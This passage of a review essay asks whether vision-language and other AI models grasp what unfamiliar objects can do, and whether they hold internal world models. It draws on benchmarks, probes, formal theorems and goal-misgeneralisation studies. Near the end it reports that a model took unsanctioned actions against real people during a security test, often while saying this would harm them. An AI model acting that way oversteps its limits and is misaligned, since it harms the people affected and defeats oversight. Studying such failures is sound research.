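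### Removing an essential part

A model that doesn't notice that a mug has no bottom will presumably say the mug can hold coffee, however much it knows about liquids. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when an essential part is missing.

The researchers made 452 pairs of pictures, each with a photograph of an ordinary object and an edited copy missing one part, such as the spout of a kettle or the handlebar of a bicycle. The model sees one picture at a time and must classify the part as clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The pairs are similar to matched pairs, but not every missing part destroys the object's main function. A mug without a handle, for example, would still hold coffee.

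Nine models took the test in October 2026. Three people answered the same questions without knowing which pictures had been edited. The last column of the table shows the results when a model was told, after answering, that an object detector had not found the part.

| | Correct on originals | Correct on edited pictures | Correct on edited pictures after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 97.6% | (not tested) |
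| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 61.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 62.6% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% | 59.7% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 57.7% |

The people's score is slightly inflated, because the researchers re-edited any picture that most people got wrong. But the gap between people and models is very large, and all nine models failed on the same 73 edited pictures. The models' wrong answers more often described the missing part as clearly visible than as hard to see.

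Naming a part in a question might lead a model to say that the part is there. To check this, the researchers asked five of the models to list every part they could see. The models left out the removed part in only 51 to 80 percent of cases, compared with 10 to 14 percent for parts that were present. After a correction for ordinary omissions, the five models ranked in the same order as before, so the wording of the original question can't be the main cause of the errors.

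The object detector's report helped every model, but 44 to 85 percent of their initial errors remained. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from looking again, because the report contained the answer and the request to reconsider may itself have encouraged the models to change their responses.

These errors could arise because the model fails to detect the gap, or because it has the information but still answers according to what such objects usually look like. To look for this information, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish edited pictures from originals using the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Given one picture of each kind, the probe would pick out the edited one about 89 to 94 percent of the time at almost every stage of processing. But after writing out its reasoning, the model identified the part as missing in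 only 29 percent of the edited pictures.

This suggests that the model had information it did not use, although the probe may have detected traces of the editing instead. In a related check, a probe on an area far from the missing part did as well as one on the correct area.

When the researchers told the model that it was a careful visual inspector and asked it to work step by step, it recognised 46 percent of the missing parts instead of 29 percent. The rate at which it wrongly reported parts as missing from the originals rose only from about 3 to 7.5 percent. This suggests that at least some of the failures didn't come from a fixed limit on what this model can see.

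The questions about broken tools in PhysToolBench test whether models can tell what an object can still do, which *MissingBench-Verified* does not test. Some models did even worse on these questions than GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues found that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered only 22.9 percent correctly. The edited objects in *MissingBench-Verified* are altered examples of known kinds, so they are at the first step of the novelty scale.

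### Invented objects with invented names

A model can't remember the usual parts of an object that has never existed. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make pictures of 90 things, each with an invented name. Thirty were familiar things such as a chair, and 30 were combinations such as a cross between a boar and a toaster. The other 30 were designed from scratch not to resemble anything real, which puts them at the fourth step of the scale.

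The researchers then altered the pictures in 11 ways, such as changing the colour, distorting the shape or removing parts, in up to 20 increasingly drastic stages. Five models rated from 1 to 7 whether an original and an altered version could have the same name. Thirty people did the same for 800 pairs, giving 2,400 judgments.

People and models agreed fairly well about which changes matter. Colour had little effect, while adding or removing parts had a large one. But the models extended the names further than people did. By the tenth stage of removing parts or distorting the shape, people's average rating was below 3, meaning they disagreed with using the same name, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6.

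One of the five models, Qwen2-VL, also rated 1,000 pairs of completely unrelated objects. It gave 30 percent of them a 6, meaning it would use the same name for both objects, so some of its apparent agreement with people may come from a tendency to answer yes. The five models are small or fairly old, and Luo and colleagues tested none of them.

This experiment tests naming, not function. Nobody asked what the invented objects could do, and nobody could try them out because they exist only as pictures. A part that the image generator removed may have been essential to some use or just decorative. The experiments with children showed that people can separate names from functions, so a model that applies a name too broadly might still judge correctly what an object can do.

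One result bears indirectly on function. By the final stage of alteration, people rated the invented objects about two points lower than the familiar ones, while the models treated both much the same. This may be because people know what makes something a chair, so they can accept a damaged one, but can judge a "dax" only by its appearance. Tür and colleagues suggest that the models rely mostly on visual similarity in both cases.

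### Changing the body

An affordance depends on the agent as well as the object, so researchers can also keep the object the same and change the agent. In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) described six small mobile robots to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Each robot was a cylinder with a single ability: scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting. The models received pictures and videos of 100 everyday objects, such as books, pebbles and metal rods, and listed what each robot could do with them and, for comparison, what a humanoid robot could do.

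The researchers compared these lists with people's labels using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect list and falls when the list includes wrong affordances or leaves out right ones. For the human-like robot, Claude scored 0.53, GPT-5 scored 0.51 and Gemini scored 0.36. The models often listed other actions a person could take, such as throwing a ball or squeezing a stuffed toy. These are sensible, but the labels covered only pushing, picking and lifting, which partly explains the low scores.

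For the cylindrical robots, Gemini did best, with an average of 0.50. The models suggested fewer human actions and got better at identifying what a robot could push, so they were clearly responding to the description of the body. But the description of the pushing robot included the word "push", so a model could give the right action without working out how the robot would make contact with the object.

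The lifting robot is more informative, because its ability depended on its position. It could lift things only if it could get underneath them, so the labels counted only objects above its body as liftable. GPT-5 and Claude said that it could lift objects on the ground. One would expect this mistake from a model that associates small objects with lifting and doesn't work out where the robot would have to be. However, lifting was possible in only 11 of the labelled cases, so the test gives little evidence of how often the models can get it right.

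The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic or wood, but the models also suggested a golf ball, a screwdriver and a paint pot. Jones and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the models do not understand materials. Some of the examples are weak evidence for this, since many golf balls have a plastic cover and many screwdrivers have a plastic handle.

Overall, the models left out correct affordances much more often than they added wrong ones. They also did better with food and sports equipment than with construction items, which fits the idea that they rely on what people commonly do with things. All the objects were familiar, but this kind of test is still useful because the body was new, and much less has been written about what a half-metre cylinder can do with a book than about what a person can.

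### Which routes the results favour

These experiments mostly support two of the five ways Ana might have identified the nutcracker: recognising the object and associating parts with uses. The evidence for each comes from different models and differs in strength.

The evidence for association is clearest for GPT-5, which could name the right action from a part's name as well without the picture as with it. This evidence is only moderately strong because it comes from 19 objects and one answer per question. Since the names were enough to answer, a model that could also reason about hinges and buttons would not have needed to. GPT-4o mini's results also suggest association, but less clearly.

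More data supports the case for recognition. Nine models from 2026 often reported parts that were not there, as expected if they had recognised a kettle and answered based on the parts kettles usually have. The failure is well established, since it appeared with 452 pairs of pictures and two ways of asking. The explanation is less certain, because the models may have had trouble seeing that some parts were missing. GPT-6 Astra was not given this test. Its results without pictures on Humanity's Sixth Sense show only that it used the pictures when it had them, which rules out recalling the answer from the words but no other way of reaching it.

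None of the experiments gives much support to the causal route, but they don't rule it out. Few of the questions required it. The experiments also provide almost no evidence about whether models compare an object with a similar kind of object or reason about what its maker wanted.

Above all, every experiment here that asked about actions or missing parts used familiar objects, for which recognition is a quick and usually reliable way to find the answer. The patients with semantic dementia could no longer rely on recognition, but they still chose the right novel tools. A model that can't recognise an object might also have another way to find the answer, and only a test of function with unfamiliar objects could show whether it does.

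## What a correct answer implies about an internal world model

Researchers disagree about what a world model has to contain, and the answer determines whether correctly predicting what an unfamiliar object will do is evidence of one. Some have adopted a definition precise enough to prove that certain abilities require a world model and other abilities do not.

### A formal definition

The definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by acting. It starts with a set of states that the world can be in and a set of actions that the agent can take. A transition function then gives the probability of each possible next state:

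P(s′ | s, a)

This function gives the probability that the world will next be in state s′ if it is now in state s and the agent takes action a. For example, s might be a walnut between the jaws of Ana's tool and a might be a squeeze of 50 newtons. The function could assign a probability of 0.7 to the walnut cracking, 0.2 to it slipping out and 0.1 to nothing changing (invented numbers). *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of this function whose errors stay within a certain limit.

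Others use the term more loosely or more strictly. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, accepts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. That covers every row of the table below. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that a system must predict and also find the mechanism in the last row.

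| What the system represents | Example with Ana's tool |
|---|---|
| How things are now | The pin is 2 cm from the jaws |
| What usually comes next | A nut between the jaws usually ends up broken |
| What would follow from each action | A hard squeeze would break the nut and a light one would not |
| The law that produces these results | The force at the jaws depends on the distances from the pin |

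A system can learn what usually comes next just by watching videos. But as Zhu points out, its predictions then average over whatever the people in the videos happened to do. It might expect nuts in nutcrackers to break without representing that the squeeze breaks them. To predict what an unfamiliar tool would do when someone uses it, a system needs to represent the effects of actions.

A system can also predict accurately without representing anything about the world. Many systems predict a compressed summary of the next state instead of the next picture. Zhu gives the extreme case of a system that produces the same summary for every situation, and so would always predict the next summary perfectly.

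### What long tasks require

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent must have an internal model of its surroundings if it succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks. Their result limits a 1991 proposal by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model and that an agent that keeps looking and reacting does not need an internal copy of it.

The agent receives a goal, sees the state of the world and everything that has happened so far, and chooses an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as picking up a nut, putting it between the jaws and cracking it. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as cracking the nut or finding somebody who can.

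The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to a depth of n, it only has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed 90 percent of the time, this agent has to succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

The theorem is that the choices of any such agent determine a world model. For n greater than 1, the error in each transition probability is limited as follows, where P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate:

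|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The estimate therefore improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error scales roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices. Suppose the agent is a robot with Ana's tool, and each squeeze cracks a walnut with a probability of 0.7. The observer wants to learn this probability without watching any squeezes. The observer gives the robot a goal that involves squeezing ten fresh walnuts and can be achieved in two ways. The robot can press a green button and then crack at most k of the walnuts, or press a red button and then crack more than k. The observer repeats the offer with different values of k and notes only which button the robot presses.

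| k | Chance of cracking at most k | Chance of cracking more than k | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

The best possible agent switches to green when k reaches 7. The researchers' algorithm subtracts a half from 7 and divides by the number of attempts, 10, to get an estimate of 0.65. (The proof of the general bound doesn't subtract the half, so its estimate here would be exactly 0.7.) Each attempt counts as two sub-goals and the button as one more, so the depth is 21. For a perfect agent at that depth, the bound on the error is about 0.145.

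If δ were 0.5, the robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the algorithm's estimate would lie between 0.55 and 0.75. With 1,000 attempts instead of ten, the bound for a perfect agent would fall to about 0.014. A robot that chose well between such long goals would need very accurate information about the squeeze somewhere in whatever produces its choices, however it was built or trained.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

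- The agent can see the complete state of its environment.
- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- The transition probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent has at least two actions to choose from, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

Few kitchens satisfy all of these. A cracked walnut stays cracked, for instance, so the robot would need an endless supply of fresh ones.

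The method can still work when an agent doesn't meet the regret bound. Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their algorithm in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, but the algorithm still recovered transition probabilities from the most experienced agents, with an average error of 0.066 using goals of depth 10 and 0.031 using goals of depth 300. These agents were built to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that agents built without one will acquire one.

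Agents that look only one step ahead are also an exception. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but not how good it is. A robot that prefers the nutcracker to a spoon makes the same choice whether the nutcracker works 70 percent of the time or 7 percent, as long as the spoon works less often. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices place no limits on what the transition probabilities could be.

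### From naming a function to using an object

Saying that Ana's tool is for cracking nuts doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because it is a single answer with no sequence of sub-goals. Choosing the best tool from a picture, as in *PhysToolBench*, is closer to what the one-step agent does. A system can get every such question right by ranking the tools correctly, without representing how likely any of them is to work or what would happen next.

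Success at many multi-step tasks with new objects would come closer to showing that a robot has an internal world model. To use an unfamiliar tool to crack nuts, press on caps and lift sugar lumps in various orders, and to choose sensibly between long plans with different chances of success, a robot would need a lot of information about what the tool does. No robot experiment described so far comes near this standard. A2-VLA, for example, learned each of its tasks from demonstrations and succeeded in about a third of its trials with new tools.

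Two gaps would remain even for such a robot. The first is that real objects have hidden properties. A robot can't always see that a hook is made of soft rubber, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about things it cannot observe.

The theorem also concerns new goals in an unchanging environment, whereas moving the pin of Ana's tool changes the transition probabilities. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) is more relevant here. It implies that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. In practice, this favours tests with matched pairs over tests that only use new tasks for the same object.

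Neither theorem shows how the agent uses what it has learned. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the regret bound just as well as a robot that simulated each squeeze. Richens and colleagues accept this and claim only that the information is present in the agent's choices.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A system can also predict well without learning the law behind what it predicts. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions of their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits had learned something like Newton's law.

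Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect), even in solar systems that were not in its training data. The unseen systems were new examples of a known kind, the first step of the novelty scale.

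The researchers then used a method they call an inductive bias probe. Many rules can fit a handful of examples, so the rule a system adopts after seeing only a few reveals what it already assumes. They made 100 small sets of examples in which each answer depended only on the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained a separate copy of the network on each set and looked at its answers for new orbits. If the network relied on the Newtonian state, the copies should have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, they often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

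A second test was about force itself. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on examples of the correct force, then had a program search for a formula that described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not mention distance at all. When a simple method had direct access to the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information.

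Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. A transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9 percent of the time. But when the researchers trained it on new tasks that depended only on the position of the pieces, it often gave different answers for identical boards reached by different sequences of moves. It also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same legal moves. It seems to have tracked the board mainly to the extent needed to predict moves.

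Training on games still helped with some other tasks. On the task of saying which player had more pieces, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one that had not. It had therefore learned something about the board, though not a representation that it applied consistently. A model trained on descriptions of tools could likewise learn enough about corkscrews to answer the usual questions, but not enough to predict what one made of wax would do.

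The researchers also gave a smaller test to three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could presumably have recited Newton's law, so being able to state a law is evidently different from recognising when it applies. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence about how well the models could use the law if they knew it was relevant.

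### Reading a network's internal activity

Liu and colleagues investigated why the orbit network had failed. Its makers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own label, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the network's representations of these labels, they got an R² of 0.86. A network with a distorted map can't accurately calculate the distances that Newton's law requires.

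They therefore trained new networks on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to make the networks less sensitive to their own errors. They then used one set of linear probes to look for the gravitational force in the networks' internal activity, and another to look for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse. The table shows the R² for networks given either the last two positions or the last 100.

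| Positions the network could see | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw only a few points of an orbit at a time represented force almost perfectly, as in Newton's account, while the one that saw many represented the ellipse, as in Kepler's. Networks that saw more points also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Judged only by its predictions, the network that had not learned Newton's law would have seemed to understand physics better.

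This is a good reply to the claim that transformers can't represent Newton's law. But a network that is given only two positions needs something equivalent to the force, because it can find the next position only by continuing the planet's last movement and correcting it for gravity. The experiment was also simpler than the original, with one planet orbiting a fixed centre. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the Newtonian representation would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

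The figures of about 0.9 also show why probe results need careful interpretation, since a probe can partly recover the force even from a network that mainly represents ellipses. Vafa and colleagues add that probes may be able to read several descriptions of the world from the same activity, but can't show which one the network uses. In Othello, for example, probes gave different results when researchers described the pieces by colour than when they described them by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was.

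Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by altering the representation and seeing whether the output changes as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues object that this risks circular reasoning, since an agent that adapts consistently to such changes is already behaving as if it had a causal model. They also acknowledge that probes can detect knowledge that an agent's choices don't reveal, for instance because the agent plans badly.

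Something similar seems to have happened in Luo and colleagues' study, where a probe detected many edited pictures in which the model did not report the missing part. This is evidence that the model had information about an object's structure, but not that it predicted what the object could do. The evidence would be stronger if a probe could recover, say, the force at the jaws of Ana's tool for pin positions the probe had not been trained on, and if altering this value inside the model changed its answer.

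### Pulleys that are connected and pulleys that are not

Researchers can also test for knowledge of a mechanism by keeping its parts but changing how they connect. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, did this with pulley systems, which psychologists have long used to study how people imagine machines in motion. A system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 2, you pull half as hard but pull twice as much rope.

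The models received the code for drawing each diagram rather than a picture of it. The code gave the positions of the ropes, pulleys and weight. The parts were familiar but their arrangements were new, so the systems were new examples of a known kind, which is the first step of the novelty scale.

The first study used 810 diagrams of pulley systems with mechanical advantages from 1 to 5. Some contained extra pulleys that only changed the rope's direction, and unconnected parts served as distractions. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, gave the exact answer 23 to 26 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for guessing. Their estimates tended to rise with the true advantage, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.65. Irrelevant details such as the height of the ceiling had little or no effect. The number of pulleys best predicted the estimates, which suggests that the models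 were mostly counting pulleys. Only GPT-4o's estimates still rose with the true advantage after the researchers controlled for the number of pulleys and other features.

The second study paired each of 30 working systems with a jumble of the same parts, so counting parts could not help. The models had to say which had the greater mechanical advantage, and were right 81 percent of the time on average. They often justified correct answers by citing differences that did not exist, such as a larger number of pulleys. So they could detect that something was wrong with the jumble, but their explanations did not reliably show how they detected it.

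In the third study, the faulty systems looked properly connected, but pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. Only two of the models were still available. GPT-4o chose the working system 55 percent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 46 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o's small advantage was probably luck, because the systems it judged correctly when they appeared on the left tended not to be the ones it judged correctly when they appeared on the right.

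The third study is the closest of these experiments to moving the pin on Ana's tool, since the parts are the same and only their arrangement determines what they can do. The results are what one would expect from a system that associates pulleys with easy lifting and tidy diagrams with working machines. But the study has two serious limitations. Robertson and Wolff did not test people, many of whom would find it hard to imagine a pulley system from drawing code. Both models also date from 2024, so we can infer little from their failure about what the models of late 2026 can do.

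*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) showed models a simulated scene and an action and asked them to choose the picture of what would happen next. The wrong pictures showed the result of a different action or a different starting scene. This is almost a direct test of the transition function, because the correct answer depends on both the state and the action. GPT-4o, one of the 15 models tested, was right 71 percent of the time when a robot arm lifted something but only 30 percent of the time when it pushed something.

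Gao and colleagues tested perception separately from prediction and found perceptual errors too. For example, some models tended to judge that blue objects were moving faster than green ones. A model with this bias could make a wrong prediction even if it understood the physics. These models are now old, but later studies would also benefit from testing perception and prediction separately.

### Whether text and pictures can ground an answer

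Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that a system trained only on words could have a world model, however well it answered. Such a system has learned how words go with other words. It may connect "blade" with "sharp" and "sharp" with "cut" without linking these words to an actual edge. Yiu and colleagues make a version of this argument when they say that finding new uses for objects requires contact with the world.

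Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on natural language, and that this is because language compresses information. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, while *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A written description of a nutcracker can mention the pin and leave out the reflections on the handles, which makes it much easier to learn what follows from what. Rothschild also argues that models can't just be repeating stored answers, because no collection of texts contains an answer to every question people ask them.

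A correct answer is strong evidence that a model can learn a lot from text about how things behave. But this knowledge is about nutcrackers or corkscrews in general, and the model could not learn from its training data that the corkscrew in front of it is broken.

A picture can show that a corkscrew is broken, and an answer that depends on the break is grounded in the picture, whether or not the model grasps what the word "corkscrew" refers to. Pictures leave out weight, stiffness and friction, which people learn about by touch. But people with some experience also judge these properties by sight, and a model might learn from text and video which surfaces usually belong to soft materials. Experiments could test how far models have learned this, for example by asking about a steel hook and a rubber hook of the same shape.

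### Whether understanding requires a world model

Brooks and Gibson would have questioned whether using objects well requires an internal model. Their best evidence is that much skilled behavior consists of short cycles of looking and acting. Someone trying an unfamiliar tool can squeeze it on a nut, see the nut slip and adjust their grip without having predicted any of this.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues is a good reply to Brooks for long tasks. Their agents can also observe the world again after every action, but this doesn't help an agent choose between two long plans before starting either. For short tasks, the theorem's exception for one-step agents supports Brooks. A person needs little or no model to poke something with a stick, but needs a substantial one to choose between two long repairs that use unfamiliar tools.

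A different objection is that a world model is not enough for understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue this in *Beyond World Models*, using cases from the philosophy of science and mathematics. For example, a system that represents states and the transitions between them could check that each step of a proof is valid without understanding the proof.

One of the paper's reviewers called the argument circular, saying that if world models fall short only because Gupta and Pruthi define them narrowly, a richer model might contain what is missing. Gupta and Pruthi answered that if researchers can add any abstract concept, every ability will count as evidence of a world model and the idea can't be tested. The reviewer also pointed out that the cases show at most that world models are insufficient for understanding, not that they are unnecessary.

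A perfect physical simulation of Jack's fish catcher would not reveal what Jack made it for, but a model that also represented Jack, his goldfish and his reasons for building things could. To test the claim that a system has this broader model, researchers would have to say in advance which facts about people the model should contain, just as Andreas advises saying which questions a model can answer.

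## Whether a world model helps to predict behaviour in new situations

Someone giving a robot an unfamiliar tool might want to predict whether the robot will succeed at a certain job with it, and also what the robot will do with it if left to choose. To predict success, an observer needs to know how well the robot understands and can handle the tool. Predicting the robot's choice also requires knowing its goal.

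### Same model, opposite choices

A simple way to describe choice is to assume that an agent picks the action with the highest expected value under its own world model:

expected value of a = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

P̂ is the agent's estimate of the transition function, V(s′) is how much the agent values the next state, and Σ sums the products over all possible next states. Real agents follow this rule only roughly, but it separates what an agent expects from what it wants.

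Suppose two robots come across Ana's tool and a pile of walnuts. Neither has met a tool of this kind, but both correctly work out what it would do. A hard squeeze breaks a walnut 70 percent of the time and otherwise leaves it whole. A light squeeze, just enough to pick the walnut up, breaks it 10 percent of the time. The first robot is baking a cake, so it values a broken walnut at 10 and a whole one at 0. The second is collecting walnuts to plant, and its values are the other way round. (All the numbers are invented.)

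| | Hard squeeze | Light squeeze | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking robot | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | Hard |
| Planting robot | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Light |

The robots have the same model of what the tool does but act in opposite ways, so measuring that model more precisely would not help an observer tell them apart. The difference in expected value between a hard squeeze and a light one is 0.6 times the difference in value between a broken walnut and a whole one. As long as a hard squeeze is more likely to break the nut, the robot's choice depends only on whether it prefers the nut broken or whole.

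An agent's world model becomes more useful for predicting its behaviour once the observer knows the agent's goal. Suppose someone moves the pin, so that the tool hardly ever breaks a walnut, and leaves a hammer nearby that works half the time. A baking robot that understands the pin will pick up the hammer, but one that takes the tool for an ordinary nutcracker will keep squeezing. To predict this, the observer needs to know the robot's own model, including its mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's subjective model helps to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions because it indicates which decisions look best to that agent.

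A world model therefore limits what an agent can do on purpose, but does not determine what it will do. A robot that does not know the tool can break walnuts might break one by accident, but it could not plan to. Richens and colleagues place their theorem in a similar scheme, in which any two of an agent's model, goal and behaviour can be used to derive the third.

### Goals that do not carry over

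Watching an agent in training can mislead an observer about its goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) studied agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still got past the obstacles competently but ignored the coin and went to the end.

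Langosco and colleagues write that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of the environment's dynamics, and its goals to its understanding of the reward. In the formula above, P̂ carried over to the new levels, but V was not what the researchers had intended. They call this goal misgeneralisation.

*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises another of these experiments, which is closer to tool use. Agents learned to open chests with keys in levels that had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In new levels with twice as many keys as chests, they collected all the keys, although they could use only half of them. They had apparently learned to value a tool for its own sake.

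Language models can make similar mistakes. Gopher, an early language model from DeepMind, learned from examples to ask for missing values before working out an expression. It still asked a redundant question when nothing was missing. All of these tests used new arrangements of familiar elements, the first step of the novelty scale, so a small change was enough to distinguish the learned goal from the intended one.

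*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. Without this condition, any agent that failed through lack of ability could appear to have the wrong goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that these two causes of failure are often hard to tell apart in practice. An agent that runs past a coin may not be pursuing coins, or it may fail to recognise one in an unusual place.

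A better world model may not help if the agent has the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a separate model of what is rewarding. Improving the world model would normally reduce mistakes caused by incompetence, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a planting robot that wrongly values broken walnuts would do more damage once it understood what a nutcracker does.

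Later work has tried to predict when this will happen. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides training levels into those that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, such as reaching the end of the level, and those that do not. The risk is greatest when distinguishing levels are very rare in training and very common afterwards. If the coin is away from the end in one training level in a thousand, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so training that maximises average reward does little to correct this behaviour.

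The remedy named in the title is to minimise the agent's worst shortfall on any level. Even one level in which the agent ignores the coin then matters a great deal, however rare such levels are. But this can only work if training includes some levels that distinguish the agent's possible goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that when training does not distinguish two goals, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

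*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether an observer who knows how an agent was trained can predict what goal it will pursue in a new environment. It tests agents from over 100 training procedures in over 250 unfamiliar environments each. According to the paper, researchers still know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes the final behaviour.

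Agents built on language models usually receive their goal in words, but objects irrelevant to that goal can still influence them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), one such agent moved around a small grid. When a locked door blocked its way, it fetched the key and reached its destination every time. But objects that looked like goals but had no function in the task also swayed it. The paper conjectures that associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, competed with the instructions. The agent's ability to use keys therefore did not indicate that it would be drawn to a useless one.

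A system's answer about what an action would cause does not reliably predict whether it will take that action. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examines the conduct of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions against real people during a security test. In the accompanying technical report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often acted even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

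### Predicting success from a profile of abilities

Success is easier to forecast, because an observer can often assume that the system is trying to do the task. The usual method is to expect the system to score about the same as its average on an earlier test. But this method assumes the same chance of success on every question, and the average may not hold on a different test.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates several abilities at once. An agent may fail to find a reward that has gone behind a wall because it doesn't understand that hidden things still exist (object permanence), because it has forgotten which wall it was, or because it can't get there. If the agent does well on other tasks that need memory and navigation, the most likely cause is that it lacks object permanence. The observer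 can then predict that the agent will fail a new task that requires object permanence.

They first applied this to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in a simulated arena. Leaving out directional biases and random noise, their model is roughly:

P(success) = σ(navigation ability − navigation demand) × σ(visual ability − visual demand)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. An agent whose navigation ability exceeds the demand by 2 has a 0.88 probability of managing the navigation. If its eyesight equals the demand, it has a 0.5 probability of seeing the reward, so its overall probability of success is 0.44. The model multiplies the two probabilities because being able to reach the reward doesn't help an agent that can't see it.

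Burden and colleagues set aside a fifth of the tasks and used the rest to predict the agents' results on them. For agents that succeeded between 20 and 70 percent of the time, this worked better than using their average scores. But the tasks set aside came from the same competition, so this shows only that the method can predict results on new examples of the same kinds of task.

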